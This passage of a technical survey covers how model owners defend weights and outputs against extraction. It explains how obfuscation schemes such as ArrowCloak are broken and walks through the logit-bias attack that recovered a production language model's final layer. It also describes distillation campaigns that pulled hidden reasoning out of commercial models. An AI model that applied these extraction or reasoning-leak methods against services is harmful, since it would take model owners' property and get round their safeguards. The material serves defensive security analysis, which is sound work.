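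As in TransLinkGuard, the correction for each fresh pad takes as much arithmetic as the computation that the trusted machine hands over. If the trusted machine saved time by mixing corrections from a small stored set, it would have the weakness that Saini and colleagues found. They list SLIP among the designs that prepare noise in advance but did not attack it.

### What ArrowCloak's shared direction reveals

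Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak using only the disguised weights and the public model that the owner had fine-tuned. They sent no queries to the protected model and needed no training data. On a version of BERT, the attack took less than 12 seconds.

| Model and task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 categories | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
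| BERT, positive or negative sentences | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative sentences | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |

Liu and colleagues gave no black-box figures, but Zhou and colleagues measured 68.4% for a similar image model on the same photographs and 58.2% for BERT on the same sentences. Liu and colleagues also recovered a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and the copy's output agreed with the original's on 98.35% of the test data. Their copies of two image generators were less exact, differing from the originals in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

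ArrowCloak fails because all its masks lie along the same direction, $v$. A single disguised column looks random, but hundreds of columns that each contain some multiple of $v$ make it the most prominent direction in the matrix. An attacker can then ignore that direction and compare the private columns with the public ones in the remaining dimensions. BERT's columns mostly have 768 entries, so this leaves 767 dimensions in which the two still resemble each other.

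The argument from learning with errors doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break. Its designers would have had to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem. That is not enough, because even a simple sum can be written as a special case of a very hard problem. Liu and colleagues found further faults in the arithmetic, and the matrices lack the randomness that learning with errors requires. MOSAIC, a preprint from July 2026, had already pointed out a flaw in the argument, although it did not attempt to recover any weights.

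An owner could use more secret directions. Liu and colleagues tried this with BERT and compared the TEE's work with what it would take to run all the protected matrix multiplications inside the TEE:

| Secret directions | TEE arithmetic, relative to running the protected layers there | Copy's agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
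| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

An agreement of 48% is no better than guessing, because the task has two possible answers. But with a mask that lowers agreement this far, the TEE does as much arithmetic as if it ran those layers itself. Even a mask with 64 directions would be slow to undo. If a TEE is 30 times slower than a graphics chip, as estimated for earlier partitions, undoing that mask would take nearly four times as long as the chip's own multiplication, and the attacker's copy would still be very good.

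The attack requires the right public model. When Liu and colleagues tried a version of GPT-2 that other developers had trained independently, the copy's accuracy fell to 51.8%, close to chance. ArrowCloak might therefore still protect a model with unpublished starting weights, though the experiment doesn't rule out other kinds of attack.

### A weakness of the whole family

Since simple disguises fail one at a time, a designer might try stacking several. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four building blocks, in any order and however often the designer repeats them, is equivalent to

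$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ is one sparse mask, $L$ one low-rank mask, $D$ one scaling and $\Pi$ one permutation. Shuffling twice is the same as shuffling once in a different order, for example, and two low-rank masks add up to one of slightly higher rank. A designer therefore gains nothing from long chains of these steps, and a single method that defeats this formula defeats every scheme in the family.

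Zhou and colleagues built such an attack and tested it on BERT, an image model and two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were classifying photographs, judging whether a sentence is positive, and deciding whether one text answers a question or follows from another. Their attacker knew the public model behind each private one and had at most 1% of the training data. These are average accuracies over ten pairs of model and task:

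| Disguise | Building blocks | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box access) | none | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter | sparse mask | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | permutation | 90.6% |
| TSQP | scaling | 90.5% |
| LoRO | low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | 90.3% |
| Full combination | all four | 90.0% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box access) | none | 62.5% |

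All six disguises gave almost no protection. For instance, when the larger Qwen2.5 was tested on judging sentences, a copy made from weights disguised with ArrowCloak was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a copy of the unprotected model and 69.5% for one made with black-box access.

The directions of the columns survive all four building blocks. Permutation reorders the columns and scaling stretches them, but neither mixes one column with another. A sparse mask has to leave nearly every weight unchanged to keep computation low, and NNSplitter alters only about 0.002% of them. A low-rank mask affects every weight but leaves most of each column's dimensions free of noise. Hiding more would require more secret numbers, and undoing the disguise would then take more computation.

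The designers' own tests could easily miss this, because the disguises stop a thief who only copies the file and tries to train it further. When Zhou and colleagues used the disguised weights directly as the starting point for a copy, the copy's accuracy averaged about 40%, well below what an attacker could reach with the public model alone.

LoRO and ArrowCloak also change their secrets regularly. According to Zhou and colleagues, this can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another version of the same weights, and one mask exposes what another hides. Attackers defeated BDPL in a similar way, by averaging over fresh noise. But keeping the secrets fixed wouldn't protect ArrowCloak, because Liu and colleagues' attack needed only one disguised version of each matrix.

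These experiments have limits. Zhou and colleagues tested how each scheme transforms weights, not the complete systems, and ran each test in the main comparison only once. All the private models came from known public ones, none had more than about 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks involved choosing labels, not writing text. Still, the attack succeeded against every disguise on every task and did far better than black-box access, so chance or a few implementation details seem unlikely to explain the results.

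### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues then proposed an extended scheme with two new building blocks. The first turns each exposed column into a combination of two original columns, so no original direction remains visible on its own. The second does the same to the rows, and the TEE mixes the input to match. Each mixture involves only a few numbers, so the TEE can undo it with little computation.

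They ran their attack against this scheme on nine pairs of model and task. The copies averaged 62.2% accuracy, about the same as with black-box access, compared with 89.7% for the strongest earlier disguise. The image model's copy was much less accurate than one made with black-box access (53.4% against 68.4%). But the smaller Qwen2.5's copy was much more accurate at judging sentences than its black-box equivalent (66.9% against 51.2%), so the disguised weights may still have revealed some information.

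The extended scheme took about as long as ArrowCloak, and neither is fast yet. For one of BERT's 12 layers and an input of 768 tokens, the prototype took 903 milliseconds with the extended scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. Of the 903 milliseconds, removing the disguise took 447, moving data between the processors 312, preparing the disguise 139, and computing on the graphics chip only about 5. Part of the delay is due to the prototype, which ran Python inside the TEE and sent data through a slow connection. But counting multiplications clearly leaves out much of the time a disguise adds in practice.

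Zhou and colleagues tested the extended scheme only against the attack they had built for the older disguises, and did not adapt that attack to the new building blocks. They say they do not claim a formal security guarantee. ArrowCloak had also reduced the accuracy of copied models to nearly the black-box level when its designers tested it against an attack built for earlier schemes.

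## What an operator can still change after release

Whether an operator can still protect a released model depends mainly on who controls the machine it runs on. In their survey of extraction from language models, Zhao and colleagues conclude that architectural defenses, which change a model's internal structure, are hard to retrofit and suit new models best. Output controls change only the model's answers, so a provider can add them as a separate layer in front of a closed model already in service.

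This rule of thumb is sound but has exceptions. TransLinkGuard, one of the survey's two examples of an architectural defense, can be applied to a model that is already trained, although attackers later reversed its obfuscation. Output controls help only if the operator still serves the model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues also rate each type of defense against each type of attack, from "high" to "minimal". They don't explain their scoring, so the ratings are their own judgments, and some are hard to defend. They rate output control "high" against copying a model's behavior, but their examples are watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the answers that help an owner recognize a copy but don't prevent copying. They also rate architectural defense "high" against general copying, even though TransLinkGuard, a defense of this type, still lets an attacker query the device.

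### Hosted models

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can still replace almost everything, including the weights, the serving code, the hardware and the rules about who gets an account. But it can't take back the answers it has already given, or any surrogate model trained on them.

A surrogate can also be released publicly. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai) extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* noted that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the accusation is true, no change to Claude's interface can now affect that copy.

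### Models on customers' devices

When the model runs on customers' phones or cameras, the owner can send an update with new weights, a new disguise for the weights, or code that runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The owner can also encrypt the new version and release the key only to devices that pass remote attestation. But the old files remain on every device that never installs the update, and anyone who has copied them can keep using them. Changing only the disguise can help an attacker, who can then compare two disguised versions of the same weights.

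The hardware limits what an update can add. A survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review found that masking, obfuscation and encrypted communication need too much computation for the microcontrollers in small sensors. Protection built into the chip, such as checking software at startup, was still practical, but an owner can't add it to chips already sold.

A TEE could also count queries and stop answering after a fixed number, much as a hosted service limits an account. This might work for an app that people use a few times a day. But a security camera that processes 30 frames a second makes about 2.6 million queries a day, so any limit that allowed normal use would also give an attacker enough queries to extract the model.

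The most thorough change is to remove the model from the devices and run it on a server. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that rules in healthcare and finance often restrict sending data to outside servers, which is one reason companies run models on devices. Users also could no longer work offline.

### Published weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the owner can publish a better version, change the license for future releases and ask websites to remove copies, but none of this affects the files people already have. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not delete the copies people had saved.

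Anyone with the weights can remove the software the owner put around them, including output controls, query limits and filters. Record-level differential privacy still holds, so Google could publish VaultGemma without weakening its guarantee. But the owner has to train the model with DP-SGD before publishing it. If a published model turns out to have memorized patients' records, retraining it with differential privacy protects those patients only from people who never got the earlier version.

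### A leak that providers closed in serving code

A hosted provider can act quickly, as it did in one recent case. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract exact weights from a language model in commercial use. The attack recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The last layer turns $h$ internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

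$$z = W g$$

Here $g$ is the list of internal numbers for a given prompt, $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $z$ is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a mixture of the same $h$ columns of $W$. If an attacker collects the scores for more than $h$ prompts, the later lists are all combinations of earlier ones. The attacker can find $h$, the model's internal width, by counting how many lists are independent. A standard matrix calculation then recovers $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns. For the same reason, an attacker can detect pads mixed from a few stored vectors, like those in the attack on TransLinkGuard.

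The services did not return full lists of scores. They returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the top five tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to the score of any token, for example to make the model avoid a word. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual winner $R$. From the returned values $y$, he could calculate the original score of each biased token $i$ relative to the winner:

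$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B$$

If adding a bias of 20 to a token's score put it 5 points above the top unbiased token, its original score was 15 points below that token's. Each query revealed four scores this way. For babbage, which has a width of 2,048, an attacker needed a little over 2,048 scores for each of a little over 2,048 prompts, or at least a million queries. Carlini and colleagues used fewer than 4 million queries to find the width, for about $2, and fewer than 40 million to recover the whole layer, for about $12.

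"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also reports finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full output layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but they did not extract either.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing. The models were still vulnerable on January 1, 2024. By the time the paper appeared that year, OpenAI and Google had both changed their interfaces, without having to retrain a model, to block the attack or make it more expensive.

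The paper lists several possible changes. A provider could remove the bias option, although some customers use it to control what the model writes, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. It could also refuse queries that both use a bias and ask for probabilities, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much. Another option is to disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to the finished last layer and feeding them random noise. This changes the architecture but needs no retraining. Carlini and colleagues used it to make the small version of GPT-2 look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768.

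Some information could still leak, because Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks that need only the bias option and the model's top token, with no probabilities. They warned that other settings, such as the temperature, might reveal scores too, but they saw no obvious way to extend the attacks beyond the last layer, because the steps before it are not linear. None of the changes hindered an attacker who trained a surrogate on the model's text.

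### Hiding the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the most valuable text for that attacker, so most providers hide it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of their reasoning along with the full answer. A provider can add such a summary in serving code.

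Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries are enough. They used another model to expand summaries and answers into approximate reasoning, trained a small surrogate on the result, and compared it with surrogates trained on the original reasoning. In an experiment with open models, the surrogate trained on approximate reasoning did worse at first. They then trained both further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. After this, the two performed almost equally well.

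Results were similar with reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The surrogates had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only mathematics, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that rival laboratories train. But those laboratories already use reinforcement learning, and earlier tests of defenses mostly left it out.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that suggests the opposite. OpenAI trained copies of one student model either on exact reasoning or on what users normally see: answers, summaries and tool use. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the students trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests and kept some of that advantage after further reinforcement learning. The studies differ in model size and type of task, and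 OpenAI's students learned from the visible material itself, not from reasoning reconstructed from it. Hiding the reasoning probably makes a copy worse or more expensive, but it doesn't prevent copying.

Providers can also refuse a whole category of questions. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity queries stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Such refusals are practical only if the provider is willing to turn away honest customers who ask the same questions.

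### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

A summary does not help if attackers can get the hidden reasoning itself. Interfaces often return this reasoning encrypted, so that a customer can send it back for the model to continue from. Javaheri and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers got a weaker model from the same family to reveal a stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI describes a similar method in the July campaign, in which attackers got the models to reproduce protected reasoning.

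Anthropic and OpenAI both responded with new rules that limit where a model's reasoning can be used. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic stopped older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. With two other models, accounts created since August 31 can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have similar rules. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that if a customer changes an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed it.

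The companies also use classifiers, separate models that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods cut the data attackers harvest by 90% to 99%. Anthropic measured this on its own platform, by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, and KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has checked the figure.

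Even a cut of that size would leave attackers with a lot of data. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to its largest known campaign, and the same reduction would have left the equivalent of 1.5 million to 15 million. The upper figure is more than MiniMax collected in the campaign Anthropic reported in February. The measure also leaves out final answers, which attackers can still collect.

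Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a service that receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 wrongly blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. KultureGeek notes that honest customers may find this hard to accept.

OpenAI tested its new defenses with software that kept adjusting its attacks. When the software tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, it succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first protected, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and its new defenses. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

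These are large improvements, but they don't measure what a retrofit alone can do. Besides changing the serving code, OpenAI trained the new version of the model to recognize and refuse extraction attempts, and the published figures don't separate the effect of that training from those of the classifiers and interface rules. The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests. They cover only hidden reasoning, so they don't measure how well a rival could copy the model from its ordinary answers.

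### Checking accounts and watching queries

A provider that hosts a model can also limit who sends queries. In February, Anthropic announced detection systems, behavioral fingerprinting (recognizing related accounts by how they behave) and stricter checks on accounts for education and research, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security*. Anthropic also shares signs of attacks with other laboratories. By October, it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying campaigns. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

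Monitoring works better on groups of accounts than on single queries. A request for the steps of a proof looks the same whether a mathematician or someone building a training set sends it. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for patterns across many related queries, but they found from public reports that providers mostly detected such patterns afterwards.

Anthropic now seems to ban accounts faster in some cases. KultureGeek reports bans less than two hours after an operation begins. At the peak rate of the largest known campaign against Anthropic, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, attackers could collect almost 250,000 exchanges in two hours. That is a small part of a campaign on that scale, but many times more than any of the classifier attacks described earlier needed.

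Account checks don't stop anyone from buying logs of legitimate users' conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes. A provider could forbid customers to sell their conversations, but enforcing the ban is a legal problem that better monitoring won't solve.

### Changing how the model picks its words

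*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes a defense that leaves the reasoning visible but makes it worse training material. It changes the step in which the service picks each token. The provider uses a small model of its own to stand in for the attacker's surrogate, and estimates how much training on each possible token would harm it. The service then picks token $y$ with a probability proportional to

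$$\exp\!\left(\frac{z_y}{\tau} + \lambda a_y\right)$$

where $z_y/\tau$ is the usual score divided by the temperature, $a_y$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. If two tokens have equal scores but one has a value of $\lambda a_y$ that is higher by 1, the service picks that one 2.7 times as often. Over a long chain of thought, many such small preferences are supposed to add up to a text that is still plausible but teaches a surrogate badly. The provider's own model needs no retraining.

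In the original tests, surrogates learned much less from the protected model's text than from ordinary text of the same quality. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the comparison at three strengths, which reduced the protected model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The surrogates did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those trained on text from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on unprotected text. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the protected text still helped the attacker. Surrogates stayed well behind only at the strongest setting, which made the protected model nearly useless.

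Honest customers may notice the change too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a model switch languages in the middle of its reasoning on an English question and still answer correctly. A test that checks only final answers would miss the switch.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes two other methods of this kind. One instructs the model to write reasoning that is less useful for training, and the other changes tokens after the model has written them. DOGe (2025) fine-tunes the model's last layer for the same purpose, so it requires some retraining. Press accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's defenses in 2026 mention none of these methods. Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation sampling impractical because even a 10% loss of performance would probably be too much for a commercial service.

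### Shielding a whole model on a server

An owner who runs a model on rented servers, or installs it on a customer's premises, also has to guard against whoever controls those machines. Confidential GPUs address this problem. These graphics processors have a protected mode that works with a TEE on the main processor. Nvidia introduced the first widely available one, the H100, in 2022. Data is encrypted when it moves between the two processors, and the owner can use remote attestation to check the system before releasing the key to the weights.

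The whole model can then run in protected memory at close to the graphics processor's normal speed. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a language model with 7 billion weights, which needs 14 gigabytes, fits on one. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes and has to be split across several processors, with protected connections between them. The encryption adds some delay, but usually not much for a language model, because the service loads the weights once and each prompt or answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

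For servers, this removes most of the reason for partitioning. The owner does not have to identify sensitive layers, train slices or disguise weights, and an attacker finds no exposed weights to compare with a public model. Moving a finished model onto such a server requires no retraining and does not change the model's answers.

However, the customer needs a confidential GPU, which phones and cameras don't have. The owner also has to trust the chip's isolation, and a customer with the server in his own building has plenty of time to look for a way around it. Like any TEE, a confidential GPU protects only the weights, so the distillation campaigns of 2026 would have worked just as well against a model running on one.

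### The defenses compared

The table covers the main defenses. "Replacement model" means that the owner has to train a new version and put it into service.

| Defense | What it changes | New training? | Where an owner can add it later | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | the training run | yes | only in a replacement model | recovering training records |
| Noise on finished weights | the weights | no | simple convex models only | recovering training records |
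| PMixED | the fine-tuning and the choice of tokens | yes, on each shard | in a replacement for a hosted model | recovering training records |
| BDPL | labels near the decision boundary | no | hosted classifiers | searching for the boundary |
| TEESlice | the architecture | yes, for the private slices | in a replacement model, on devices with a TEE | reading the weights |
| Disguised weights, such as ArrowCloak | the stored weights | no | devices with a TEE | reading the weights, though known attacks undo most versions |
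| Whole model in a TEE or confidential GPU | the hardware | no | any machine with suitable chips | reading the weights |
| Hiding scores and full reasoning | the answers | no | hosted models | recovering the last layer; training on the reasoning |
| Classifiers that block extraction | the serving code | not for the main model | hosted models | drawing out hidden reasoning |
| Training the model to refuse extraction | the weights | yes | only in a replacement model | drawing out hidden reasoning |
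| Antidistillation sampling | the choice of tokens | not for the main model | hosted models | training on the reasoning |
| Account checks and monitoring | who can ask, and how much | no | hosted models | collecting answers on a large scale |

Nearly all the defenses an owner can add without retraining the model require either that the owner control the service or that the model run on suitable hardware. The exception is adding noise to the trained weights, which works only for simple models.

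### Replacing a live model

If a defense requires retraining, the owner also has to test the model again, because the earlier tests don't apply to the new model. OpenAI published a full safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for what was, judging by its version number, a modest update. The report covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, as well as safeguards, threat modeling and the company's internal use of the models. A company that retrained a model with DP-SGD would have to do the same work. It would also have to find out which abilities the noise had weakened, since the loss can be large and uneven.

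A customer that has tested its product with one version of a model and adjusted its prompts to suit it has to do both again when the model changes. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was more capable by most measures, but so many users objected to the change in style that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. A model retrained with differential privacy would probably be less capable than the one it replaced, and most users would not notice its main benefit.

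Smaller changes also affect customers. KultureGeek reports that some had to adapt their software to Anthropic's new rules for reasoning. Anthropic applied one of those rules only to accounts created since August 31, which probably spared older customers some disruption but left their accounts without that restriction.

Providers usually keep several versions in service to give customers time to switch. On January 1, 2024, OpenAI was still offering ada and babbage alongside a newer babbage and two versions of GPT-3.5. Attackers can use an old version as long as it remains available, and the new version's defenses don't protect it. An old version can also weaken a new one, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Running two versions also requires servers with enough memory for both.

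Changing defenses after release takes time. OpenAI traced the campaign against its protected reasoning back to the first week of July 2026. It published the safety report for GPT-6.2 on November 17 and described the new safeguards three days later, more than four months after the campaign's first activity. It had already disrupted the campaign by other means. Attackers can adapt to a replacement model much faster, as MiniMax did within a day of a new Claude release.

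### Protections that interfere with each other

Each defense covers only some attacks, so an owner will usually want several, but they don't always work together. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to find out which combinations fail.

One of the combinations was DP-SGD with a watermark. To watermark a classifier, the owner adds about 100 unrelated pictures to the training data, each with a chosen label. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to label certain traffic signs "frog" or "truck". If a rival's model gives the same odd labels, it is probably a copy. The watermark works only if the model memorizes these few unusual examples, which DP-SGD prevents.

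With $\varepsilon = 3$, the share of watermark pictures that got the chosen label fell significantly on all three of Szyller and Asokan's datasets. They counted a fall of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy stayed close to its level with DP-SGD alone, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the weakened watermark. A weakened watermark may still be useful evidence. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match only about 10 of 100 randomly chosen labels, so even 50 matches would be hard to explain by chance.

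Szyller and Asokan tried adjusting the strength of each protection and found no setting at which both worked well. They had more success when they redesigned the ownership check so that it no longer depended on the part of training that DP-SGD affects. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for deliberately misleading inputs, also conflicted with some ownership checks, but the same approach did not help there.

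Defenses in the serving code can conflict with privacy. To recognize one attacker behind thousands of accounts, a provider has to store and compare queries from all its customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling queries this way is itself a significant privacy risk. For example, a hospital that trains its model with DP-SGD to protect past patients might still put current patients' privacy at risk by logging every question doctors ask about them.
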